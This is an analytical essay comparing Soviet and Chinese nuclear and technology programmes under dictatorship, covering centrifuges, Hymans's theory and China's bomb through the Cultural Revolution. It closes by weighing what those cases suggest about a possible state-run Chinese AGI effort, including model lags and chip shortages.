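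Credit for the centrifuge is disputed. Bukharin attributes the 1952 concept to Russian experts in the German physicist Max Steenbeck's group, while Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* gives more credit to the Germans. One of them, Gernot Zippe, regained his freedom in 1956 and was astonished to find the West far behind. He rebuilt the machine in Virginia from memory. The Americans kept their diffusion plants, in which they had invested heavily. Bukharin estimates that in 2004 a unit of enrichment cost about $20 in Russia and $70 in the United States, though cheap Russian labour and electricity explain part of the gap.

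The Soviets also led in fusion research, one of the fields in which Gannes reports that an American specialist rated Soviet work highly. In 1950 Sakharov and Tamm proposed holding hot gas in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, the idea behind the tokamak. They did so after considering a letter from Oleg Lavrentiev, a soldier without a degree, so this idea did start with someone low in the hierarchy. By 1968 a Moscow tokamak had reached far higher temperatures than any rival, and British physicists confirmed the result with their own instruments in 1969. American laboratories then copied the design. The layered hydrogen bomb of 1953 was another original Soviet design.

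The table sorts these projects by what their managers knew when they began.

| Project | Goal known to be feasible? | Route known? | Clear test of success? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked at its first test |
| Ryad computers | Yes | Yes | Only for each machine | Worked, but the lag continued |
| N1 | No | Partly | Yes | Four failures |
| R-7 and Sputnik | No | Partly | Yes | First in the world |
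| Gas centrifuge | No | No | Yes | First large-scale use |
| Tokamak | No | No | Partly | World lead by 1968 |

Four of the six cases fit badly or only partly with the common verdict, which predicts success in the top two rows and failure in the others. It is more accurate to say that the Soviets did well when a small group of specialists could aim at a definite result, and badly when they had to keep improving a product with thousands of parts and users. For example, a computer could match IBM's 1965 model perfectly and still be out of date. Six projects are too few to prove this, especially as writers tend to choose the best-known Soviet achievements.

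### The Pentagon's scorecards

American officials compared the two countries' military technology every year in the 1980s. In 1986 the Pentagon judged the United States ahead in 14 of 20 important technologies and level in the other six, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'*. The CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) appears to list 15 American leads, three ties and two Soviet leads (conventional warheads and nuclear warheads). The counts evidently depended on close judgements.

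The American lead was smaller in weapons already in service. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reports that in 1988 the Pentagon rated American technology equal or superior to Soviet technology in 25 of 31 major weapon systems.

The gap was smaller partly because the Soviets put new technology into weapons faster. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) puts Soviet military technology about five years behind American technology overall, and five to 15 years behind in computing. But it estimates that the Soviets moved computer technology into deployed systems an average of six years faster than the Americans. Once leaders approved a weapon, its designers largely froze the technology in it. This lowered the risk of failure, and regular upgrades kept the weapon from becoming obsolete.

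The Pentagon had a motive to exaggerate Soviet progress, because it published its findings while Congress was deciding its budget. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, said that each year's report highlighted a different Soviet challenge. In January 1991, less than a year before the Soviet Union collapsed, Air & Space Forces Magazine printed a Pentagon chart showing the technological balance still moving in Moscow's favour in several areas.

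The choice of technologies may have had the opposite effect, because the list of 20 was heavy on electronics, where the Americans were strong, and left out chemical weapons, where the CIA thought the Soviets led the world. The US Department of Defense's *The FY 1986 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development and Acquisition* (1985) also credits the Soviets with notable advances, including antisatellite weapons, titanium submarine hulls and nuclear power in space, and says their defence research could be "quite innovative if necessary".

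The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about twice as much as the United States on military research. If the CIA priced Soviet engineers at American salaries, the estimate overstates what Moscow paid. But even if Soviet spending only roughly matched American spending, the Soviet Union was getting a poor return, because it stayed five years behind. The CIA called Soviet research productivity "notably poor".

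### Accuracy, warhead weight and reliability

Alexander (1978), in *The process of Soviet weapons design*, found that Soviet weapons were usually simple, shared many parts and improved in small steps. Their technology was less advanced than that of American weapons, but this often did not reduce their military value.

For nuclear missiles, accuracy and explosive power can partly replace each other. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. A warhead's ability to destroy a protected target such as a missile silo is roughly proportional to K in this equation, where Y is its yield:

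K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

The exponent arises because the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area with the square of the radius. Halving the CEP therefore has the same effect as increasing the yield eightfold, so a 125-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 200 metres is about as effective as a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 400 metres. The Soviets long relied on heavy warheads and large missiles, while the Americans relied more on accuracy.

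Soviet missiles became much more accurate in the 1970s. In 1981 the Pentagon placed three of them "in the forefront of ICBM technology", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*. By 1985 most Western analysts quoted by Gannes considered the two sides' strategic weapons about equally accurate. These were estimates, because the Americans could not inspect the Soviet missiles, and in 1985 the CIA reportedly lowered its accuracy estimate for one of the three, the SS-19.

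Reliability was a more lasting weakness. Solid fuel is safer to handle and easier to keep ready than liquid fuel. The United States deployed a solid-fuel intercontinental missile in 1962, but in 1985 the Pentagon still described the Soviet Union as making the transition. The Soviet navy kept only about 15 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, compared with more than half of the American ones. This was partly deliberate policy, but Soviet submarines also needed more repairs.

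### Whether coercion explains the pattern

Mass terror ended after Stalin's death in 1953. The Soviet lag in computing then grew, which suggests that terror had not been the main obstacle to Soviet research. Terror cannot have been essential to Soviet success either, since the R-7, the tokamak results and the large centrifuge plants all came later. Officials also punished failure less harshly. Korolev had spent years in prison and labour camps under Stalin, while his successor, Vasily Mishin, only lost his post over the N1.

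Terror may still have had delayed effects. Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, fell out over the N1's fuel, so Korolev had to turn to an aircraft engine designer with little experience of rockets. Glushko had given evidence against Korolev after being arrested himself in 1938, and some writers consider this one source of their hostility.

Rocket and computer engineers worked under the same government and economy, so neither coercion nor poverty can explain on its own why one field led and the other lagged. Central planning explains more of the difference. A rocket programme could get special treatment from its suppliers, but a chip industry needed pure chemicals, precise machines and good software from hundreds of factories, and the state could not give them all top priority. The plan rewarded most of these factories for quantity. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a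 study of Soviet technology policy, describes how the Soviet elite increasingly realized that concentrating resources on a few projects could not raise quality across the economy.

Secrecy probably made this worse by keeping military advances out of civilian factories, and the Pentagon listed secrecy among the Soviet weaknesses. The tokamak benefited from openness because foreigners could check the results. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, since the rocket programme succeeded even though it was so secret that the public did not learn of Korolev's role until he died.

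Low income limited what the Soviets could spend on projects such as the N1. But Japan was also much poorer than the United States in the 1960s, and it caught up in computers within about 15 years, which is evidence against income as the main cause of the Soviet lag. Japan's record does not prove that planning was the main cause, because Japanese companies had access to Western licences, equipment and customers, while Western export controls denied the Soviets much of the best equipment.

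Milder forms of coercion continued after 1953, and one of them, the ban on starting private companies, may have mattered for new fields. In 1957 eight engineers in California quit the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, because they disliked how he ran it. They found an investor and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, where one of them, Robert Noyce, devised a practical microchip two years later. Soviet engineers could change jobs by then, at least outside secret work, but they could not start a rival company because that kind of private enterprise was a crime. The state used criminal law to keep its monopoly, so it is hard to separate planning from coercion here.

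## Checking the findings against China and other dictatorships

The Soviet Union had police terror, central planning, poverty and war damage at the same time, so its history alone cannot show how much each of them mattered. Other dictatorships have tried to build nuclear weapons, and some succeeded while others failed. Their treatment of scientists also varied, sometimes from one year to the next in the same country.

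### Hymans's theory of slow bomb projects

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans asks why building a bomb seems to have become harder as the technology has aged. He counts seven countries that began dedicated projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) report these figures in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* and debate the book with Hymans.

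Hymans argues that a project's results depend on its management, and that it runs well when its scientists have professional autonomy. By this he means that they have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal, usually out of national pride. Governments that work through rules and offices, which he calls legal-rational, tend to leave their experts alone. In a neo-patrimonial state, which depends on the ruler's personal power, little stops the ruler from interfering. Hymans told The Diplomat that the culture of such states tends to "stifle scientific and technical professionalism" (Keck, in *Jacques E. C. Hymans*).

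His count of early successes leaves out Germany and Japan, which both worked on a bomb during the war and failed. He presumably excludes them because neither effort became a full project. Including them would make the early record seven successes in nine attempts.

Hymans also compared the projects' efficiency with an index of government capacity that runs from −1 to 2. After he corrected an error, the correlation was −0.57. If he measured efficiency as the number of years a project took, the negative sign means more capable governments finished sooner. The square of the correlation is 0.32, so the index would account for about a third of the variation between projects. Hymans calls the measure very crude.

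One of the reviewers, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, lists ten countries that score 0.5 or less on this index: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia. The table below divides all 17 projects by score and starting date.

| Project began | Low-scoring countries | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 2 of 2 succeeded | 5 of 5 succeeded |
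| 1970 or later | 2 of 8 succeeded | 1 of 2 succeeded |
| Total | 4 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 7 succeeded |

The totals support Hymans, but most of the low-scoring countries started late. Before 1970 both groups always succeeded, and after 1970 the second group contains only South Africa, which succeeded, and South Korea, which gave up under American pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which introduced inspections, also came into force in 1970. Hymans agrees that these controls have had an effect in recent years but thinks the projects' internal problems mattered more. The counts are not enough to tell whether he is right, so his argument depends on evidence from individual countries.

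### The Soviet exception

Fuhrmann objects that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial when it built its bomb, yet ran the second most efficient project in history. He says the Soviet case may support Hymans's claim that autonomy helps, but not the claim about which governments allow it. The United States also fits Hymans's argument poorly, because it built the bomb fastest but scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index.

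Hymans attributes the Soviet success to the leaders' respect for the project's autonomy. In a lecture reported in the University of Louisville's *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success*, he said that scientists or engineers, rather than a dictator, ran the early successful projects, including the Soviet one. This is only partly true, because Beria directed the whole project and the leadership insisted on the American design for the first bomb, RDS-1. That bomb is therefore better evidence that catch-up work can succeed with limited autonomy.

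Hymans replies that he was describing a spectrum, which Fuhrmann treats as two separate categories. He argues that institutions make good or bad management more likely, but that an unusual manager or unusual circumstances can outweigh them. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A historian who already knows the result can usually find someone who protected the scientists in a project that succeeded and someone who interfered in one that failed. It would be fairer to rate the scientists' autonomy before looking at the outcome.

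Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans gives too little weight to how badly leaders wanted the bomb, since the Americans were fighting a world war when they built theirs. Hymans answers that he compared only countries whose leaders had already committed to building the bomb, and that a leader's enthusiasm can also do harm if it leads him to interfere.

### Iraq's ten years without a bomb

Iraq is Hymans's main example of a ruler's power ruining a project. In the 1980s its scientists were trying to enrich uranium with magnets, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge. In May 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took charge. Hibbs (2013), reviewing Hymans's book in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, writes that Kamel abruptly switched to centrifuges, bought equipment on the black market, where foreigners could notice it, and set deadlines that frightened the scientists. In August 1990, two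 weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he ordered a crash programme. By the end of the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars on the bomb, and its centrifuges had not accumulated any enriched uranium.

The scientists learned to protect themselves. According to Hymans, they split into hostile factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than making it. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in The New York Review of Books that they kept Kamel happy with technical reports he could not understand.

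Gaurav Kampani, another of the reviewers, doubts that interference caused the failure. He points out that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the project's directors, who insisted on his own type of magnetic separator instead of the proven American one and kept the teams from sharing information. Iraq was also short of engineers and industry. Kampani also questions whether Saddam's rule made complex projects impossible, since Iraq managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

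Part of the answer to the last question is that those jobs were easier. Iraq's longer-range missiles, for example, were mainly modified Soviet Scuds. The years before 1987, when nobody was interfering, are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the scientists still had good reason to be careful. The police had earlier arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, another leading nuclear scientist, and Jafar spent time under house arrest after trying to defend him. But Kampani is right that Jafar's mistakes were his own. Experts with autonomy can still choose the wrong machine, so somebody has to be able to tell them when they do.

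Iraqi officials had little chance of checking their scientists' work, because secrecy kept the project away from outside experts. Argentina went wrong in the same way. Juan Perón, its ruler until 1955, had alienated the country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian who falsely claimed to know nuclear secrets. Beria could not judge physics either, but he could compare his scientists' work with American results.

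### Libya and North Korea

In *Unclear Physics*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares Iraq with Libya. According to a Wilson Center summary of the book, she argues that state capacity did much to decide how each project ended. The summary says that Iraq "almost managed it", while Hymans calls the Iraqi project a debacle. The empty centrifuges support Hymans, at least on where the project stood in 1991.

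Libya never came close to building a bomb. Bernstein, drawing on her book, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency sent lecturers there to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but nobody attended and the lecturers gave up. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, tried to buy a finished bomb from China. In the late 1990s he turned to the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, who sold him centrifuges and the design of a Chinese weapon. The Libyans could not make the centrifuge plant work, and Gaddafi abandoned the project in 2003. Libya had so few scientists that it made little difference whether they worked in freedom or in fear.

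North Korea is harder for Hymans's theory to explain, because few states depend so much on one family's personal power. The Wilson Center's *Why Some Nuclear Programs Fail and Others Succeed* contrasts North Korea's success with the failures in Iraq and Libya. In 2012 Hymans told Keck that the ruling family's management style had greatly slowed the work. After at least 30 years, he said, the country had only a minimal explosive device and no usable arsenal. North Korea has since carried out at least four more nuclear tests. Most estimates put the 2017 test at well over 100 kilotons, and the country has also flown missiles that could reach the United States. Hymans was right that the project was slow but underestimated what it could achieve. A ruler who can fund a programme for decades may get the bomb even with poor management.

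### Mao's decision and Soviet help

China is the best country to examine closely because it built its weapons quickly under a dictator, and its scientists' position changed several times during the work. The Chinese call the programme "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which covers nuclear bombs, missiles and China's first satellite. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Zuoyue Wang, 2010) traces how its scientists fared.

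The United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and again in 1954. That October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to help Mao Zedong build a bomb and advised him to rely on Soviet protection. On 15 January 1955 two scientists, Qian Sanqiang and Li Siguang, brought uranium samples to a meeting of the Chinese leadership, and Mao decided to build a bomb. He expected Soviet help but said China could build one without it.

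Khrushchev soon gave way. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and, in October 1957, promised prototypes of a bomb and missiles. In June 1959 it postponed the bomb indefinitely, citing its test-ban talks with the Americans and British, and a year later it withdrew its advisers from China. Tong Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, gives another reason, which is that Mao had alarmed Khrushchev by speaking of accepting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. The Chinese named their bomb effort Project 596, after the year and month of the postponement.

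China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, 117 months after Mao's decision but only 64 months after the Soviets broke their promise. Hibbs says the work took about half a decade, which seems to be based on something like the second figure. The Soviet crash programme took 48 months and the British project 69. China's time needs the same kind of allowance as the Soviet one, because Soviet engineers had designed the Chinese enrichment plant at Lanzhou and delivered much of its machinery before they left.

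The project also depended on people who had come home by choice. About 2,000 scientists returned to China from abroad between 1949 and 1956, most of them from the United States. They included Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom the American government had driven out. Of those who joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 109 received senior posts and made up a quarter of its senior researchers. Many believed that science could make a poor and humiliated country strong, so the government didn't have to coerce them.

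### The purge of 1957 and Nie's rules

Mao did not trust these scientists. He thought people with a Western education belonged to a hostile class, and the party should use them while it reformed their thinking. In 1956 he encouraged open debate, but the following year the party punished its critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. It branded about 300,000 people enemies and sent many of them to labour camps. The Academy lost 167 scientists to the campaign, including 11 members of its most senior committees. Wang finds that the nuclear physicists suffered less than others. But the victims included Shu Xingbei, one of China's best-known physicists and a former colleague of the bomb designer Wang Ganchang, so the purge deprived the project of people it might have used.

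After the Soviet advisers left, the party needed its own scientists much more. Wang Ganchang and other senior physicists moved to the bomb project full-time. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programmes, heard that local party committees were treating experts like junior technicians and sending them to do farm work. He told officials at the missile academy that they had to trust the people they were asking to do the job.

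Nie then drafted a set of rules, the Fourteen Points, which the party issued in July 1961. The rules required officials to trust scientists politically and protect them from interference, and guaranteed scientists five full days of research in a six-day week. That guarantee suggests that political meetings and manual labour had been taking up much of their time. Most scientists received higher pay and promotions in these years. The first test came 39 months after the rules were issued.

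The rules gave scientists better conditions but no right to refuse an assignment. Yu Min, a theorist who preferred basic research, had to work on the hydrogen bomb and later said that he'd had no choice. But he also said that national feeling had motivated him, according to Caixin Global's obituary, *China’s ‘Father of the H-Bomb’ Dies at 93* (2019). People assigned to a project without their consent can still work on it willingly.

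### Building through the famine

China paid for the project during the worst famine of the century. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialize the country rapidly. By 1962 at least 30 million people had starved to death. Many officials wanted to stop the weapons programme. Nie argued that it would protect the country and improve its conventional weapons, and he won because Mao supported him.

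Hymans divides the Chinese leadership into a faction around Mao, which wanted personal rule, and one around President Liu Shaoqi, which wanted to govern through rules and institutions. He says the project did well when Liu's side was stronger. Liu's side did have more influence when the Fourteen Points appeared, but the project survived the famine because of Mao's personal power, which complicates Hymans's account. Hymans acknowledges elsewhere that Mao's interest in the bomb both helped and harmed the programme.

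The main weapons base, Base 221 or Factory 221, was on the Jinyintan grassland in the western province of Qinghai. Construction began in August 1958. The government drove herders and farmers off the land, and they suffered starvation and executions, according to The Independent's *Plant 221*. Yin Shusheng, a former police official in the province, later told the story in *The Agony of Jinyintan* (2021). The American government had also removed families from Oak Ridge, but it did not starve or shoot them.

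The base's staff lived much better than most Chinese. Wei Shijie, a physicist who arrived in 1964, remembered earning several times as much as physicists outside the programme and being able to get Maotai, a strictly rationed liquor. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Factory’ emerges from cloud of secrecy* reports that most of the 30,000 people stationed there celebrated the 1964 test without knowing that they had helped to build the bomb.

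Soldiers at Lop Nur, the test site in Xinjiang, had no warning about radiation. The Japanese physicist Jun Takada estimated that fallout from the Chinese tests killed at least 190,000 people. This figure is probably much too high. Hui Zhang, a nuclear physicist at Harvard, has since found that almost all the largest bombs exploded at about 3,000 metres or higher, where they would have sucked up far less soil than explosions on the ground, and so produced less local fallout. As with the Soviet exercise at Totskoye, the lack of open records makes a better estimate difficult.

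### The Cultural Revolution reaches the weapons bases

China tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic bomb. Its scientists worked out the design largely by themselves. Yu Min's group found the main idea in late 1965, some months before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, in which young radicals and rival party factions attacked officials, teachers and experts. The 1967 test is therefore mostly evidence about the calmer years before the Cultural Revolution.

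In Beijing, radicals attacked 131 of the Academy's 170 senior scientists. Political persecution killed 106 of its scientists across the country. Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Nie tried to protect the weapons institutes by putting them under military control, but the violence soon spread to the military. In June 1968 attackers beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a British doctorate who ran the development of rocket materials. Zhou then had armed guards protect several hundred weapons scientists and engineers.

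Zhou's list came too late for Yao and did not protect the staff in Qinghai. Between 1969 and 1971, according to Zhao, about 80 per cent of the managers at the nuclear weapons facilities and 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians were persecuted. Those killed included Wu Jilin, whom Zhao identifies as the director of the base, and many of its ablest experts. Investigators detained Wei and many colleagues and accused them of organizing secret groups for assassination and sabotage.

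These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang's statement that only weapons scientists escaped the worst of the violence. At the Academy in Beijing, 77 per cent of senior scientists were attacked, compared with 90 per cent in the weapons facilities. The two accounts may define persecution differently, or the protection may have worked in Beijing in 1968 and then failed in Qinghai. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* also found that violence reached the weapons regions even though Mao had made special provision for scientists.

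Nie could not protect himself either. From 1967 to 1969, radicals attacked him for the Fourteen Points and for his "blind trust" in experts. He had to confess in writing to Mao that he had encouraged the scientists too much and criticized them too little.

| Date | Weapons and space work | Position of the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | Decision to build a bomb | The party improves their pay and status |
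| 1957–60 | Soviet help begins and ends | Purge of critics, then the Great Leap |
| 1961–65 | First atomic test; hydrogen bomb design | Nie's rules protect them |
| 1966–68 | Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Attacks begin; partial protection |
| 1969–71 | First satellite, on 24 April 1970 | Mass persecution at Base 221 |
| 1982 | First underwater launch of a missile | Persecution has ended |

China launched its 1970 satellite in the middle of the persecution, so terror did not stop all the work. But Zhao Jiuzhang, the geophysicist who had led the satellite project from 1958, was among the Academy's dead and did not live to see the launch. Results also appear years after the work that makes them possible, so the damage should have shown up mainly in the 1970s.

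### The submarine missile

Hymans sees this damage in China's attempt to build a missile for submarines. Work began in 1967, so the project ran through the Cultural Revolution. He says that politics came before science in these years and that the Chinese needed about a decade after Mao's death to make significant progress again.

Kampani replies that development of the missile was still slow when China had stronger institutions and easier access to foreign technology. China first launched it successfully from under water in 1982 and from a nuclear submarine only in 1988. Mao had died in 1976, so 12 of those 21 years came after his rule. The Cultural Revolution could still have caused some of the later delay, because universities had stopped normal teaching and laboratories need years to replace people they have lost. The task was also difficult, because the missile needed solid fuel, which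 gave the Soviet Union trouble too, and the submarine was new.

Priorities also changed when Deng Xiaoping took power after Mao. He put economic growth ahead of weapons and told the military in 1985 to be patient. His government did not even pay to make sure that China's only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States. Mao's politics probably caused much of the delay before 1976, but a shortage of money can explain part of the delay after it.

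### Coercion or shelter from it

People who think coercion works can point to China, which built atomic and hydrogen bombs while millions starved. An elected government could hardly have done that. The state took land from herders, moved graduates to remote bases and overruled officials who objected to the cost. From 1965 to 1979 the nuclear programme reportedly took more than half of all spending on defence research. Like the Soviet project, China's experience suggests that coercion can secure resources.

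China's experience does not suggest that coercing scientists made them more productive. The work on both bombs went best between 1961 and 1965, when Nie's rules limited what the party could do to scientists. The food supply and the output of enriched uranium also improved in those years, so the rules cannot explain all of the progress. But their effect is easier to see in China than in a comparison of two countries, because the ruler and the goal stayed the same while the scientists' treatment changed.

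Protection in China was a favour, as it had been for Khariton's physicists, and Mao could withdraw it. Wang contrasts the purged scientists with professors at the University of California who lost their posts in the 1950s for refusing to take an anti-communist oath. Many of the professors found work at other universities, especially private ones, but every scientist in China worked for the government, so a purged physicist had no other employer.

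Chinese weapons scientists also fared worse than Soviet ones. Bernstein repeats an old story that Stalin told Beria to leave the physicists alone because they could always shoot them later. The story may not be true, but China came close to doing this, as the mass persecution at Base 221 began after both bombs had worked. Beria wanted the bomb and also controlled the police, whereas Nie and Zhou had to protect their scientists from people they did not command. This may be one reason for the difference.

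### How China remembers the programme

Since the late 1990s the Chinese state has presented its weapons scientists as models of patriotism. In 1999 it gave 23 of them a special medal, including Yao Tongbin and Zhao Jiuzhang, who had both died because of the state's own political campaign. Base 221 is now a museum. *Once Secret, China’s Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes visitors walking through its workshops and reconstructed scenes of the early workers' lives.

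Wei published his memories as an autobiographical novel, which first appeared online from 2009. Zhao finds that its main events match the historical record, although he could not confirm a serious radiation accident in Beijing that Wei describes. Schools and journalists still invite Wei to tell the approved stories of sacrifice. When some soldiers who had worked at the test site sought medical care, the authorities silenced them because they saw public appeals as a threat to stability.

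Even independent historians depend partly on material the state has allowed to be published. Hui Zhang reconstructed China's 46 nuclear tests with the help of recollections that former weapons workers have published since the 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026). Like the Soviet memoirs, these recollections come from survivors who mostly take pride in their work. They probably exaggerate how willingly people served and say too little about the herders, the soldiers and the dead.

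Wang's account of Nie and Zhou as wise protectors also needs some caution, because it relies heavily on published chronicles of their lives, and the party's documentation office compiled the one on Zhou. After Mao's death, the party blamed the Cultural Revolution for many of China's failures and praised the leaders who had resisted its excesses. Its historians therefore had a reason to exaggerate both the good that Nie and Zhou did and the delays that the radicals caused. The claim that Nie's protection made the bomb possible depends partly on this account, but the dates of the tests and the killing of Yao do not.

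## Applying the comparison to an authoritarian state's AGI project

China built its nuclear weapons in a state programme, with scientists the government assigned to it. As of late 2026 there is no public evidence of a similar Chinese programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies do most of China's AGI work, with money, guidance and growing interference from the state. The bomb programmes are therefore mainly a guide to what might happen if the state took over, though a few of the findings already apply.

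### What exists in China

Yu's *China’s Approach to AI* (2026) explains that in China the state plans power stations and data centres together and steers state-linked buyers towards Chinese chips, while companies compete to build the models. An official slogan describes this arrangement as "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the industry's growth to private firms. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a Chinese-American race to AGI misleading and found no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-style project.

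Some of these companies do want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that this was his goal, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Zhipu has the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Liang still controls DeepSeek, which first took outside money in 2026. Ordinary investors got no voting rights, but the state's AI fund kept its own, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026).

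Analysts disagree about how committed China's leadership is to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project on which state institutions, elite laboratories and firms work together. It cites an AGI institute that Beijing's city government backed in 2020 and a national plan of August 2025 with AI targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

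The Chinese government promised in its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 to explore paths towards AGI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document, but a cautious one. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without all the connotations that AGI has in English.

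Zilan Qian's reading fits the evidence better. None of the measures that the Jamestown Foundation lists gave one body priority access to the country's chips and researchers, the kind of priority that Stalin's order of August 1945 gave the bomb project. But the state could change course quickly. On a visit to a technology park in February 2026, President Xi Jinping said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which cited a New York Times report.

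### Four months behind, or forty-nine

The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the first American one. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight AI models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, unlike most leading American ones, so readers often take the four months as China's lag.

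Epoch AI, however, was comparing open and closed models, not countries. Other estimates of the lag are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn a lag of four months into nearly eight. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

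Even an exact figure for the Chinese lag would measure something different from the 49 months. A project lag is the time between two countries reaching the same goal, and there is no agreed definition of what counts as reaching AGI. A model lag compares the products that companies choose to release, so it can shrink because the leader holds back its best model or because the follower rushes out its own.

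A lag in months can also hide a change in the gap between the models' abilities, which depends on how fast the leader is moving:

gap = leader's pace × lag

Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a lag of four months, that implies a pace of about 2 points a month. If the leading companies doubled their pace by having AI do more of the research, a follower that stayed four months behind would trail by 16 points.

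The lag is also poor evidence of how China would do without a leader to follow, just as the date of RDS-1 is poor evidence of what Soviet physicists could invent. Chinese companies can read American research, and American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that each country accuses the other of stealing AI capabilities. If the leading American companies stopped publishing and blocked distillation, the lag might grow, but nobody can say by how much.

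Chinese companies also do original work. DeepSeek says V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as much computing per token (a word or part of a word) as its predecessor when inputs are very long. DeepSeek's engineers had a definite target and a strong reason to save computing power. Soviet specialists also did well when a small group could aim at a definite result, as with the gas centrifuge.

### Uranium, chips and electricity

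Limits on uranium supply and heavy industry delayed the Soviet bomb more than physics did, and a shortage of advanced chips seems to be delaying Chinese AI similarly. The United States and its allies restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10²⁶, five times as many.

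Advanced chips differ from uranium in how a country can end a shortage. The Soviets found more ore, and Ord thinks low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. China has to manufacture its chips, with equipment that is extremely hard to copy. Its chip makers have made progress and now hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI processors, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. But chips, unlike stored uranium, go out of date within a few years, so China has to keep catching up.

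China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Yu thinks this abundance gives Chinese AI a strong foundation. Zilan Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that no amount of power can replace missing chips. She is right about the present, but cheap power lets companies run less efficient chips, so Yu's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories could make enough of them.

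Coercion could help such a project most by gathering chips that already exist. Beria could take a half-built car factory from another ministry, and a Chinese leader could order companies to hand over their data centres. If five companies could each manage a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their combined chips could in principle reach 10²⁶. In practice the chips differ in type and location, and the companies need them to serve customers. RAND also criticizes how the state already allocates chips to companies as inefficient.

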